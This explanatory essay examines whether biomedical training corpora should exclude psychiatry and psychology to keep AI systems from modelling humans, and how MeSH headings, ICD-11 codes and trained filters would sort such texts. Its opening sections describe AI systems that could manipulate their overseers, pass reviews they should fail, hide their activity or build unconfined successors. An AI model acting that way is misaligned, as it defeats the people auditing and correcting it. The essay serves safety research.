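# Psychiatry, clinical psychology and cognitive neurology in biomedical training data

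## Why some proposals keep human minds out of an AI's training data

A biomedical AI model learns from a biomedical corpus, a collection of papers, abstracts and clinical texts that can contain tens of millions of documents. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, would like future scientific systems to learn a great deal of biology, chemistry and physics but very little about people. They worry about human models, by which they mean whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how people think, feel, judge or act. A system with a good human model can predict what its supervisors will believe, which makes it easier for the system to mislead them.

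Psychiatry, clinical psychology and cognitive neurology (the branch of neurology that deals with damage to memory, attention and judgement) make such a separation hard, because many of their diseases are defined partly by what patients feel, think and do. For example, a drug for depression may act on a serotonin receptor, a protein on the surface of nerve cells. A paper on the receptor's shape is biology, and nothing in it would help a machine deceive anyone. But no blood test measures depression, so investigators who test the drug in a trial interview patients and score their answers about how guilty or hopeless they feel and whether they have thought of suicide. If the trial is left out of the corpus, a system can learn how the drug binds but not whether it helps. Including it adds scores based on several hundred people's reports about their own minds.

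### Audits and manipulation

The fullest statement of the case against human models is a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approval or a quick look at the evidence. Human models capture these procedures, so a system that optimises against such a model can get very good at passing the judgement while drifting away from what people want.

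Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. The engineers try it on fake city data, and the designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the system knows nothing about people, this is decent evidence that the designs are sensible, because the system had no way to aim for designs that merely look sensible to people. If it knows in detail what reviewers approve of, the same appearance is weaker evidence. They describe this as the loss of an independent audit and compare it to a student preparing for an exam from past papers instead of from the material.

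As a hypothetical example, suppose a system proposes 100 drug candidates, of which 20 work, and a panel reads the argument for each. If the system has no model of the panel and only writes up its findings, the panel passes all 20 good candidates and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 bad ones. A candidate that passes then has a 71 percent chance of working (20 in 28). If the system instead models the panel well enough to persuade it to pass 40 bad candidates along with the 20 good ones, the chance drops to 33 percent (20 in 60), even though the candidates are the same and the panel is equally careful.

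Leaving out human models does not eliminate the problem. When engineers reject a flawed output, repair the system and try again, they unintentionally select for systems whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only once per round of repairs, whereas the pressure towards approval acts on a system with a human model throughout its optimisation.

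Another argument concerns ordinary software bugs. How a system misbehaves by accident depends on what it knows, and a good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier for the system to hide its activity, get past security measures and persuade its operators. As Kumar and Garrabrant put it, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They give a toy case in which a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong. The result could be a catastrophe if the system then pursues the opposite of human preferences, but only a nuisance if it pursues the opposite of a puzzle score. They also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims. These last two concerns apply to systems that simulate people in far more detail than an AI could learn from a depression trial.

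Garrabrant later shifted the emphasis of the argument in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He says the important question is what an overseer can see by looking inside a system. With twenty years of effort, he thinks, overseers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He has no hope that they could tell whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them, so he would forbid all human modelling. This version of the argument requires the permitted subject to be far from the forbidden one. Physics is far from the study of human minds, and so is much of medicine, but that distance disappears somewhere between research on receptors and clinical trials.

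*Thoughts on Human Models* dates from before chatbots were in general use, and developers now test directly for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India in which people interacted with an AI model on questions of public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes. The experimenters measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Such tests examine finished models, so they cannot show how much a different training corpus would have reduced the ability to manipulate. *HumanLLM* (2026) is more relevant to the choice of corpus. It describes training a model to reproduce human cognitive patterns, including irrational biases and poor ways of coping. It warns, without measuring the effect, that a model which simulates these patterns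 faithfully has a greater capacity for social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people into unwise acts.

### STEM AI, the behaviorist genie and datarails

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sketched a design along these lines, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems. They would also use transparency tools to inspect what the model computes and check that none of it concerns anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger expected such a model to be much worse at tricking people but still valuable for work such as protein folding, nanotechnology and curing major illnesses.

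He also worried that a model confined to its sandbox might build other models that were not confined. Another concern was that a STEM AI could not help researchers align the next system with human wishes, because the scheme's safety depends on the model never thinking about people. It could therefore speed up technology without helping to solve the alignment problem. His sketch does not address a further difficulty in medicine. Researchers can check a predicted protein fold with physical measurements, but they need patients' reports to learn whether a drug relieves despair, so some of the promised cures depend on the kind of data that the design excludes.

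Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed an earlier and somewhat looser version in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. A genie here is a system that carries out limited tasks on request, and a behaviorist genie is one that developers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. "Behaviorist" recalls B. F. Skinner and other psychologists of his day, who described what people did without speculating about their inner lives. Because the approved class permits crude models of people but not detailed ones, a table of symptom scores might be acceptable where a patient's life story would not.

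Arbital describes a ban on modelling human minds as a very severe restriction. Among other things, it requires a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, even when the system is modelling something that people have only influenced. Read strictly, that covers most clinical data, since patients decide when to see a doctor, whether to take their pills and what to report afterwards. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano left a sceptical comment under the entry. He thought it would be shocking if developers accepted so large a loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would help much, because a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way.

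The law professor Martin Skladany, who works outside the alignment field, wants legislators to impose "datarails", a list of material that developers may not train on. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, he proposes excluding behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, anchoring and the framing of choices, and neuroscience, from the interaction of brain regions to the effect of rewards and punishments on decisions. He concedes that a system might rediscover human weaknesses from ordinary conversation. He also says that limited systems for medical research could have an exception, provided that a firewall separates them from other AI programs. He gives this exception little space, but its breadth matters because a ban on research into how brain regions interact would remove a good part of neurology.

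### The replies

Shah accepts a fair amount of this. In Bensinger's transcript, he agrees that some tasks push a system towards modelling people, and that developers perhaps should not build systems for those tasks. In a comment on the published version, he favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he rejects giving up human oversight to achieve this.

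His main objection concerns how people supervise a system. They can reward it only for results, such as whether a proof is correct, or they can also give feedback on how it reached them. Feedback on reasoning carries information about what people consider good reasoning, which the system will learn. Insisting on a system with no human model therefore means giving up much of the oversight that might catch bad reasoning early. At the start of the conversation, Shah believed that the task alone largely determined how much a system learned about people, but Garrabrant persuaded him that supervision adds a good deal. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, and might add one percent to a marketing system that was already full of it. Research on psychiatric drugs presumably falls somewhere between the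 two.

A system that learns without such feedback has to discover how to reason by blind search, somewhat like evolution, and may end up reasoning in a way nobody understands. Garrabrant granted this risk and argued only that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and that researchers had neglected one of them. Shah added that keeping a system ignorant of people protects best when the system is moderately capable. A system far more intelligent than humans, if it had goals, would have a reason to learn about the people around it, could do so quickly, and might then turn on them. Garrabrant answered that he did not want anyone to run such systems forever.

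Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list difficulties with making an AI useful without human models. People must turn each vague wish into an exact specification, and they usually leave something out. Some tasks may go better with a model of human thinking. Even a corpus of abstract problems reveals a little about the people who wrote them. Shah judged human supervision more than a hundred times as likely as avoiding human models to succeed as a complete plan. He also expected that learning to reason from people would be so much easier than learning without them that developers would nearly always choose it. Events have supported that prediction, since the leading general-purpose models all learned from huge quantities of human writing.

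By the end, the two men had traced much of their disagreement to how well overseers will be able to see what a system is doing. Shah is optimistic about this, so he has less need for a system that is ignorant by design. Neither man discussed whether a biomedical corpus should include psychiatry. One reader of the transcript suggested a middle course, in which a system might have unlimited skill at physical tasks but a narrow theory of mind, such as a five-year-old's limited ability to infer what another person believes, wants or feels. If such partial ignorance is worth having, it makes sense to identify which medical texts contribute most to a system's model of humans and remove only those.

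### What a biomedical corpus contains

PubMed, the United States government's index of medical literature, supplies the core of most such collections. It already covers some of the material these proposals would exclude. RRID's *Resource Summary Report* (2026) lists its coverage as biomedicine and health, with parts of the behavioural sciences alongside the life and chemical sciences. PubMed holds citations and abstracts, while a sister archive, PubMed Central, holds the full articles. LIMSWiki's *PubMed Central* puts that archive at about 10.8 million records. Developers cannot use all of them freely, but several million articles are available under licences that permit reuse.

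In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete inventory of HC4, a corpus they built at the health company M42 in Abu Dhabi. It contains 35.7 million documents and 89 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Part of HC4 | Documents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 24.7 million | 7.5 |
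| Full articles with a PubMed or PubMed Central identifier | 3.5 million | 27.5 |
| Other full articles from the same research collection | 1.2 million | 8.3 |
| Full articles found through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research | 5.2 million | 38.8 |
| Other journals, preprints, books, guidelines and medical wikis | 1.1 million | 7.0 |

Abstracts make up most of the documents but only a twelfth of the text. The average abstract is 300 tokens long and the average article in the second row is about 7,800, so a model learns details about patients mainly from full articles.

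HC4's developers had no reason to exclude psychology. They counted any article with a PubMed identifier as biomedical, which admitted psychiatry journals without further checks. They selected articles without an identifier by academic field, and their list of fields includes psychology and sociology as well as medicine and chemistry. Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, have no separate row in the inventory. Journals publish them alongside other articles, so a developer who wanted to count or remove them would first have to identify them.

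HC4 contains no clinical notes, the records that doctors and nurses write during care. Hospitals hold these notes under privacy law, and researchers usually get access one institution at a time, after someone has removed the names. A company that trains on its own hospitals' records may have a great many. Whether training data includes clinical notes matters considerably for what an AI learns about human minds, because the notes record what patients said day by day, which few journal articles do.

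### Filters, precision and recall

A filter is a procedure that decides which parts of a corpus to remove before training. Developers already use filters against dangerous knowledge. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to remove potentially harmful weapons-related material, and had then trained new models from scratch on the remainder. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar experiment, in which the best filters lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous biology almost to the level of guessing, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants to filter out psychology, although a text on depression in a medical corpus overlaps much more with what a model needs to know than a text on how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

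Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted, and recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removed. For example, a filter might remove 120 papers from a corpus of 1,000 that includes 100 on an unwanted subject. If 90 of the removed papers are on that subject, the filter has wrongly removed 30 papers, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. It has also missed 10 unwanted papers, so its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.

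A more cautious filter might remove only 60 papers, 57 of them correctly. That raises precision to 95 percent but lowers recall to 57 percent. Developers can usually improve one at the expense of the other, and their choice depends on whether they worry more about keeping unwanted papers or losing useful ones. At full scale, the number of errors is large. If one document in ten in HC4 were unwanted (an invented proportion), the first filter would leave in about 360,000 unwanted documents and remove just over a million useful ones.

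Document filtering removes whole texts, while token filtering removes only the words or fragments it classifies as being on the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried token filtering on medical text, drawing the line between neurology and psychiatry. Both methods require someone to first define a forget set, the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, the knowledge to keep. Precision and recall measure how closely a filter follows those definitions, so a filter could score 100 percent on both even if the definitions were poorly chosen.

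### Four kinds of text

Medical texts vary a good deal in how much they reveal about minds, even within a single specialty. Texts about panic disorder, an illness of sudden and repeated attacks of fear, show this range.

A text on mechanisms explains what happens in the body. For example, breathing air rich in carbon dioxide can bring on a panic attack in susceptible people, and a paper might trace the nerve cells that respond to the gas. A reader would learn almost nothing from that paper about how people reason.

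Diagnostic criteria are the written list of signs, symptoms and durations that a patient must meet to receive a diagnosis. For panic attacks, the list includes a pounding heart, shortness of breath, fear of dying and fear of losing control. A rating scale is a questionnaire or scored interview that turns such symptoms into a number. Both kinds of text describe inner states as a checklist. A model can learn from them that frightened people often believe they are dying, but not what one particular person does about it.

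A case narrative describes what one patient said, believed, felt and did. For example, a woman is sure that her heart will stop if she takes the train, so she turns down a promotion to avoid the commute and gives her husband a different reason. To follow the story, a model has to connect her belief to her decision and her decision to the concealment, and theory of mind consists largely of such connections.

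A technique text teaches how to change what another person thinks or does. A manual for treating panic may have the therapist ask the patient to spin in a chair until dizzy, so that she brings on the sensation she fears and finds that nothing terrible follows. The manual also covers what to say if she refuses. Therapists use this knowledge for the patient's good and with her consent, but the manual is still a set of instructions for changing someone's beliefs.

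The order is a reasonable guess based on what the texts contain, and evidence about what models learn from patient texts could change it. A single document can also contain several of these kinds of text. For example, a trial report may explain a mechanism in its introduction, give the criteria for enrolling patients, tabulate the scores and print the therapists' instructions in an appendix. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove all of it.

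### Four candidate rules

A developer who wanted a medically useful system with a weak model of humans could use any of the following rules to decide which texts to exclude. Each rule would exclude a different set of texts.

1. The rule by subject removes psychiatry, psychology and behavioural neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces behaviour), and keeps neurology and the rest of medicine. The depression trial goes. A trial in Parkinson's disease stays, even if its investigators also asked the patients about their mood.

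2. The rule by cause keeps a disease only if it has a known bodily cause or an accepted biomarker, a measurable bodily sign such as a protein level in blood or a finding on a brain scan. Huntington's disease stays, because doctors can test for the faulty gene, and its depression and irritability stay with it. Panic disorder goes, together with the work on carbon dioxide.

3. The rule by kind of text keeps mechanisms, criteria and scores for every disease, and removes case narratives and technique texts. The depression trial stays. The therapy manual goes, and so does a neurologist's account of how one patient with Huntington's disease quarrelled with his family.

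4. Under no removal, the developer keeps everything and relies on other safeguards, for example by storing the knowledge of minds in a separate set of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that engineers can switch off.

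## Sorting by existing labels: MeSH headings and ICD-11 chapters

The easiest filter to build deletes whatever someone has already labelled as mental. Librarians have attached subject headings to medical papers since the 1960s, and hospitals attach a diagnostic code to almost every visit, so a developer could use these labels without training a classifier or reading an abstract. They work well enough for easy cases such as schizophrenia, which has a psychiatric label in every system, and kidney stones, which have none. Dementia, delirium and Tourette syndrome are harder because librarians file them under both nervous system diseases and mental disorders. Doctors who treat dementia have also disagreed about how to classify it.

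### Headings and tree numbers

The United States National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, maintains a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH. Indexers attach these headings to papers in MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed. According to Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026) in *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, an article usually gets between 8 and 20 headings, which cover its main topics.

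The National Library of Medicine's *MeSH Tree Structures* describes a hierarchy of headings with 16 categories, each with a letter, such as A for anatomy, C for diseases and D for drugs and chemicals. A tree number gives a heading's position, from the general to the specific. The library's *Dementia* record lists two tree numbers, C10.228.140.380 and F03.615.400. In the first, C10 stands for nervous system diseases, C10.228 for central nervous system diseases, C10.228.140 for brain diseases, and the full number for dementia. In the second, F stands for psychiatry and psychology, F03 for mental disorders, and F03.615 for neurocognitive disorders, which also include delirium.

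Indexers give a paper only the most specific heading that fits, and PubMed supplies the broader ones, so a search for brain diseases also finds papers whose only relevant heading is dementia. Because dementia is filed under both nervous system diseases and mental disorders, a neurologist who searches the first branch and a psychiatrist who searches the second will both find these papers. A filter would use the same method to retrieve everything beneath a branch and then delete it.

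The library's records for *Delirium* (2026), *Tourette Syndrome*, *Autistic Disorder* (2025) and *Substance-Related Disorders* (2024) supply the other rows of this table.

| Heading | Nervous system diseases (C10) | Mental disorders (F03) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | C10.228.140.380 | F03.615.400 | none |
| Delirium | C10.597.606.337.500 | F03.615.350 | C23.888.592.604.339.500 (signs and symptoms); F01.700.250.500 (behaviour) |
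| Tourette syndrome | C10.228.140.079.898; C10.228.662.825.800; C10.574.500.850 | F03.625.992.850 | C16.320.400.820 (hereditary diseases) |
| Autistic disorder | none | F03.625.164.113.500 | none |
| Substance-related disorders | none | F03.900 | C25.775 (chemically induced disorders) |

MeSH lists Tourette syndrome, an illness of involuntary movements and sounds, in three places under nervous system diseases (C10). CDEK, a drug database at Washington University in St. Louis, gives them as a disease of the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), a movement disorder and a hereditary degenerative disorder. Autism does not appear under C10. Yet doctors diagnose both conditions from behaviour and history, without a blood test or a scan, and geneticists have found causes for some cases of autism. A place in C10 therefore doesn't mean that a condition has a known bodily cause,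 and a developer could not use it to apply the rule by cause.

### Three ways to delete a branch

If the developer deletes every paper with a heading in F03, the corpus loses the papers on all five conditions in the table. It also loses those on Alzheimer's disease, which sits beneath dementia in both branches, including laboratory work on proteins in dead brain tissue. But F03 covers only disorders. The National Library of Medicine's *Indexing principles for Category F* assigns normal behaviour to F01, normal psychological processes to F02, and the behavioural disciplines and their techniques to F04. An experiment on how healthy volunteers respond to a persuasive message could get all its psychological headings from F01 and F02, and so stay in the corpus. Someone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a system that can persuade its overseers would want nearly the opposite result.

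A narrower version deletes an F03 heading only if it is not also in C10. This keeps dementia, delirium and Tourette syndrome but deletes autism, addiction, depression and schizophrenia. The result is close to the rule by subject, which keeps neurology, except that this version also leaves normal psychology untouched. It splits some subjects oddly. For example, the MeSH record *Alcohol Withdrawal Delirium* (2025) is in C10, so a model would learn that heavy drinkers who suddenly stop may become confused and hallucinate. It would learn much less about why they drank, because the general heading for substance-related disorders is not in C10. This version also keeps everything written about dementia, including interviews in which daughters describe lying to a father about where his wife has gone.

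The developer must also decide whether C10 protects only the headings under it or any paper that has one of them. A trial of talking therapy for depression in people with epilepsy, for example, would have headings for epilepsy, which belongs to C10, and depressive disorder, which belongs only to F03. If one neurological heading is enough to keep a paper, the trial stays in the training data, along with whatever it contains about changing a patient's beliefs. The model loses the trial's findings about epilepsy if one unprotected psychiatric heading is enough to remove it. Such mixtures will be common because each paper has 8 to 20 headings.

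Deleting all of branch F would remove psychotherapy, which is filed at F04.754, as well as the experiment on persuasion. But the loss would be very large, because normal psychology includes a good deal of ordinary physiology. The deletion would remove a study of how mice learn a maze, and many trials of painkillers, because F02 includes pain as a sensation. It would also still miss some relevant material. The MeSH record for *Psychophysiologic Disorders* (2026) covers physical symptoms that emotions affect, but the heading appears only under signs and symptoms in category C.

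### The psychology subheading

Indexers can also narrow a heading with a subheading. According to the National Library of Medicine's *psychology MeSH Qualifier Data 2025* (2025), they can add the psychology subheading to any disease, and to techniques, groups of people and animals. It marks the psychological aspects of a psychiatric illness, and the psychological, emotional, behavioural and social aspects of any other disease. A paper on why women with breast cancer put off seeing a doctor might have the heading "Breast Neoplasms/psychology" and no heading from branch F.

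A single PubMed search retrieves every paper with this subheading. Deleting those papers would remove material on mental content from across medicine, which deleting any one branch of the hierarchy would not do. However, the subheading marks a subject and doesn't indicate how closely the text describes anyone. A heart failure trial that reports average scores on a mood questionnaire can have it, and so can an interview study in which patients explain why they hid their symptoms from their families. The rule based on kind of text would keep the trial's scores but remove the interviews.

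Filtering by these labels also misses psychological material that is not a paper's main topic. Smalheiser and colleagues point out that indexers label only a small part of what a paper discusses. This is sensible for searching, because someone looking for papers on despair doesn't want every cancer trial that mentions it in passing. But a paper without a psychological label may still have several pages about what patients felt.

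### How often the labels are wrong

People chose all the MeSH headings until 2011, when the National Library of Medicine began to use an algorithm for some journals. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) reports that algorithms have done most of the indexing since April 2022. The current algorithm, MTIX, is a neural network that in 2024 replaced MTIA, an older system of hand-written rules. MTIX works from the title, the abstract, the journal's name and two dates, so a long account of one patient in the body of an article affects the headings only as far as the abstract reflects it.

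The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) reports an overall F1 score of 74 percent for the new algorithm and 58 percent for the old one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The library calculated F1 on about 40,000 papers, using the human indexers' choices as the correct answers.

Outside librarians checked the older algorithm more directly in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025). They read a sample of records from February and March 2023 and found that in 47 percent, the headings did not adequately represent the paper's main concepts. Some headings were wrong because the algorithm had misread an acronym or a figure of speech, some were too general, and some important concepts had no heading. The librarians also found unsuitable pairs of headings and subheadings,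 which makes filtering by the psychology subheading less reliable.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a filter that deletes whole branches. If the algorithm chooses "Dementia" where a librarian would choose "Alzheimer Disease", the F1 score falls, but both headings are in F03, so the filter deletes the paper either way. Diseases may also be easier to index than most subjects. *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer* (Chen, Bullard and Giustini, 2023) describes two comparisons involving an earlier algorithm. In one, it identified diseases in grants, patents and drug indications about as reliably as human indexers. In the other, it did badly on rare terms. The harmful error is missing the concept entirely, because a paper with no psychological heading passes through every version of the filter.

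Human review improves some of the automatic indexing, but curators check only about a third of the automatically indexed papers and concentrate on matters such as genes and clinical trials. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin, in *Characterizing curation*, logged 1,084 reviewed records and found changed headings in 23 percent. The older human indexing was also imperfect. Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that indexers missed about 3 percent of randomised trials, which are among the easiest things to recognise.

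A large part of a corpus has no MeSH headings. HC4, the corpus from M42, includes more than a million full articles without a PubMed identifier, as well as books, preprints and medical wikis. A developer could use an indexing algorithm to assign headings to these texts, much as Moore, Yaqub and Sampat (2024) did for grants and patents in *Manual versus machine*. But the developer would then be using a trained classifier, and might do better to train one specifically to sort texts by field.

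### The dispute over dementia in ICD-11

Hospitals use another set of labels, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes. Its codes appear in medical records and on bills. Researchers use them to find patients for trials, and governments use them to count illnesses and deaths. A developer who trained on hospital records could use the codes to choose which records to delete, as US officials once did with insurance claims for addiction.

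ICD-10 listed the dementias in its chapter on mental disorders and Alzheimer's disease itself in its neurological chapter. In 2016, WHO's draft of ICD-11 moved the dementias from chapter 6, on mental disorders, to chapter 8, on diseases of the nervous system. Neurologists advising WHO had proposed the change. About two dozen scientific associations, most of them in psychiatry and psychology, protested, and WHO moved the dementias back in early 2017.

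EFNA's *ICD 11 comes into force, with stroke reclassified as a neurological disorder* (2022) argues that dementias should be classed as neurological because they are degenerative diseases with a clear physical process behind them. EFNA, a European federation of neurological patients' groups, compares them with stroke, which ICD-11 moved from diseases of the circulation to diseases of the nervous system. It also argues that putting all neurological diseases in one chapter would make their combined burden clearer to the governments that allocate health budgets. Claudio Bassetti, president of the European Academy of Neurology, supports both points and attributes the reversal largely to the influence of psychiatric and psychological associations.

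Some dementia charities also argued that a psychiatric label adds a second stigma to the one patients already face. In a letter to WHO, the American Association for Geriatric Psychiatry (2017) replied that these groups seemed unaware of how much psychiatrists do for people with dementia. It added that psychiatrists could lead a public education effort against both stigmas. The association's members treat the agitation, delusions and other disturbances common in dementia, and it feared that moving dementia to neurology would cut patients off from that care.

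The International Psychogeriatric Association's *World Health Organization (WHO) ICD-11* (2017) is a longer protest along similar lines. The association, whose members provide mental health care to older people, told WHO that psychiatrists in countries such as the United States would no longer be able to charge for treating dementia. It said there were too few neurologists to take over, and that neurologists usually diagnose dementia and begin treatment, while psychiatrists and geriatricians care for patients in the years that follow. Neither association estimated in its letter how many patients would lose care, and both speak for people whose fees were at stake. But their point about who cares for these patients is fair, and it holds whatever causes dementia.

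The psychogeriatric association also argued from principle that if a known bodily cause is enough to take an illness out of psychiatry, every mental disorder that results from brain damage or bodily disease should leave too, and the rest would follow as biologists came to understand them. This is awkward for the rule by cause, under which a discovery about the origin of an illness would admit its whole literature to the corpus, even though the patients' stories would reveal just as much about minds as before.

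### A syndrome in one chapter and its causes in another

ICD-11 divides dementia between two chapters, an arrangement that Gaebel, Reed and Jakob (2019) describe in *Neurocognitive disorders in ICD‐11* as an international consensus. Chapter 6 lists the syndromes, meaning sets of symptoms that occur together, and chapter 8 lists the diseases that cause them. Jessen and Broich (2025) pair the codes in *Dementia*. Dementia due to Alzheimer's disease is 6D80, and the disease itself is 8A20. Dementia due to Lewy body disease, in which abnormal protein builds up in nerve cells, is 6D82, and the disease itself is 8A22. Chapter 6 also has codes for apathy, aggression, wandering and other disturbances of behaviour in dementia.

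This division between behaviour and the brain is the one a filter would need, but it doesn't separate hospital records, because the same patient has both codes. ICD-11 also lets doctors join codes across chapters, so that one entry gives both the syndrome and its cause. If a developer deleted every record with a chapter 6 code, they would lose the brain scans and spinal fluid results of most people with Alzheimer's dementia, as well as the nurses' notes on their behaviour.

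A neurological code does not show that anyone has confirmed a cause, either. Jessen and Broich criticise both chapters for leaving out biomarkers, even though doctors can now detect the proteins of Alzheimer's disease in living patients and some researchers define the disease by them. Some codes imply the wrong cause. ICD-11 lists logopenic aphasia, a gradual loss of the ability to find words, with the frontotemporal dementias, but Alzheimer's disease usually causes it.

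WHO settled another dispute between psychiatry and neurology by giving sleep disorders their own chapter in ICD-11. Volpe (2017), in *The development of the ICD-11 chapter on mental disorders*, explains that the old division into "organic" sleep disorders for neurology and "non-organic" ones for psychiatry had become obsolete. A filter that deletes the mental disorders chapter would therefore remove some kinds of insomnia under ICD-10 but keep them under ICD-11. Even specialists lose track of such changes. The editorial *ICD-11 and mental disorders* reports that the diagnosis of dementia moved to neurology, but the dementia code 6D80 is in chapter 6, which covers mental disorders.

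### How a US agency counts mental illness

To project national spending on treatment, the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) started with codes 290 to 319, which ICD-9, an older edition, lists as mental disorders. It then excluded dementia, tobacco use, developmental delays and intellectual disabilities as outside the project's scope. This was a decision about a budget category, and SAMHSA did not claim that ICD-9 had misclassified dementia. Figueroa, Phelan and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Mental Health Disorders With Health Care Spending*, adopted the exclusion for the medical reason that dementias are neurological disorders.

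The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes the remaining codes, which include those for autism and Tourette syndrome. SAMHSA therefore counts Tourette syndrome as mental, although the gentler MeSH filter would count it as neurological. The list includes the code for delirium from alcohol withdrawal but not the one for delirium from a bodily illness, so whether SAMHSA counts delirium as mental depends on its cause.

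These choices change how a lot of spending is classified, and in a corpus of records they would change how a lot of text is classified. Altarum, a health research organisation, counted delirium and dementia as mental illness when it analysed spending in Virginia. In 2020 they made up 4.5 percent of mental illness claims but 23.8 percent of what Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, spent on mental illness in the state. SAMHSA's definition of mental illness excludes both conditions, so it would not have counted that spending.

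Figueroa and colleagues' data also show that most spending on psychiatric patients goes to care with no psychiatric label. They studied 4.4 million people in Medicare, the US insurance for older and disabled people, and sorted each claim by its main diagnosis. For patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression, mental health services accounted for about $2,000 of roughly $19,700 in average yearly spending. The rest went on physical conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. A filter that deleted claims with a psychiatric main diagnosis would therefore keep about nine-tenths of the spending. Applied to clinical notes, it might keep a diabetes nurse's account of why a frightened patient had stopped taking insulin.

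### Labels for finding, billing and counting

MeSH helps people find papers, so listing dementia in two places is convenient. ICD codes are used for billing and statistics, which is why psychiatrists and neurologists cared so much about a change of chapter, even though the disease itself was unchanged. Neither system was designed to identify texts that would teach a reader to predict another person. A developer who deletes texts by MeSH branch is treating the trees as "an authoritative subject classification system", which the National Library of Medicine, in an earlier edition of *MeSH Tree Structures*, told users not to do.

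Labels for the form of a text are better suited to filtering. MeSH's publication types include "Case Reports", and MTIX does better on publication types than on headings in general, with an F1 score of 88 percent. A developer could delete a paper only if it is a case report and has either the psychology subheading or a heading in F03, and could delete papers on psychotherapy separately. That would roughly follow the rule by kind of text at almost no expense. It would keep the depression trial and the work on proteins in dementia. It would also keep most reports on snakebites, because they have no psychological label.

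A filter based on PubMed's labels would still be imprecise. Smalheiser and colleagues note that the library's definition of a case report does not distinguish an account of one patient from a planned review of many, and indexers often give both the same label. If the first sign of a brain tumour was that a careful man gambled away his savings, the report might be indexed only under the tumour. Therapy manuals are mostly books, which PubMed does not cover, so the filter would miss most of them.

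## A trained filter that removed neurology and kept psychiatry

When documents have no subject headings, a filter must work from the text alone. In early 2026, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, explained how to build such a filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medicine out of educational web pages, tried to leave biology intact, and trained language models on what remained. Their definition of medicine includes neurology but not psychiatry, so the filter was designed to remove the first and keep the second. A developer who wanted a medical system with a weak model of humans would need a filter that does almost the opposite.

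Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether filtering could keep dangerous abilities out of a model, and were not thinking about human models. They could not afford to train models large enough to have such abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Even a fairly small model learns enough medicine to test, and medicine is close to biology, which a good filter should leave intact.

### How they defined medicine

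Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions and focused on information useful in a clinic.

| Medicine (to remove) | Not medicine (to keep) |
|---|---|
| Neurology and neurological disorders | Psychiatry, mental illness and psychology |
| Human physiology | Animal behaviour and cognition |
| Symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and other clinical information | Wellness and meditation |
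| Virology, immunology, pathology and disease | Public health and epidemiology |
| Medical genetics | Biochemistry and genetics outside medicine |
| Medical devices and procedures | Pregnancy and childcare; cosmetic surgery |
| The medical and pharmaceutical industries | Health policy and education; everyday mentions of body parts |

The paper does not explain why psychiatry is in the right-hand column. The placement is slightly odd, since the US medical licensing exam, one of the paper's three sources, has questions on psychiatric illness. But it hardly mattered for the paper's purpose, which only required a boundary that a classifier could follow and that tests could measure on both sides.

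Under the rule by subject, the first two rows would swap columns. With the current filter, a model could learn from a manual for treating panic disorder but not from human physiology research on how carbon dioxide triggers a panic attack.

The list also classifies many psychiatric illnesses in two conflicting ways. The symptoms, diagnosis and drug treatment of depression count as medicine, but depression is also a mental illness, and mental illness does not count. Dementia, delirium and addiction do not appear by name. Rathi and Radford report no test of how the finished filter treated psychiatric text, so the list shows what they intended, but the filter may have behaved differently.

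### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

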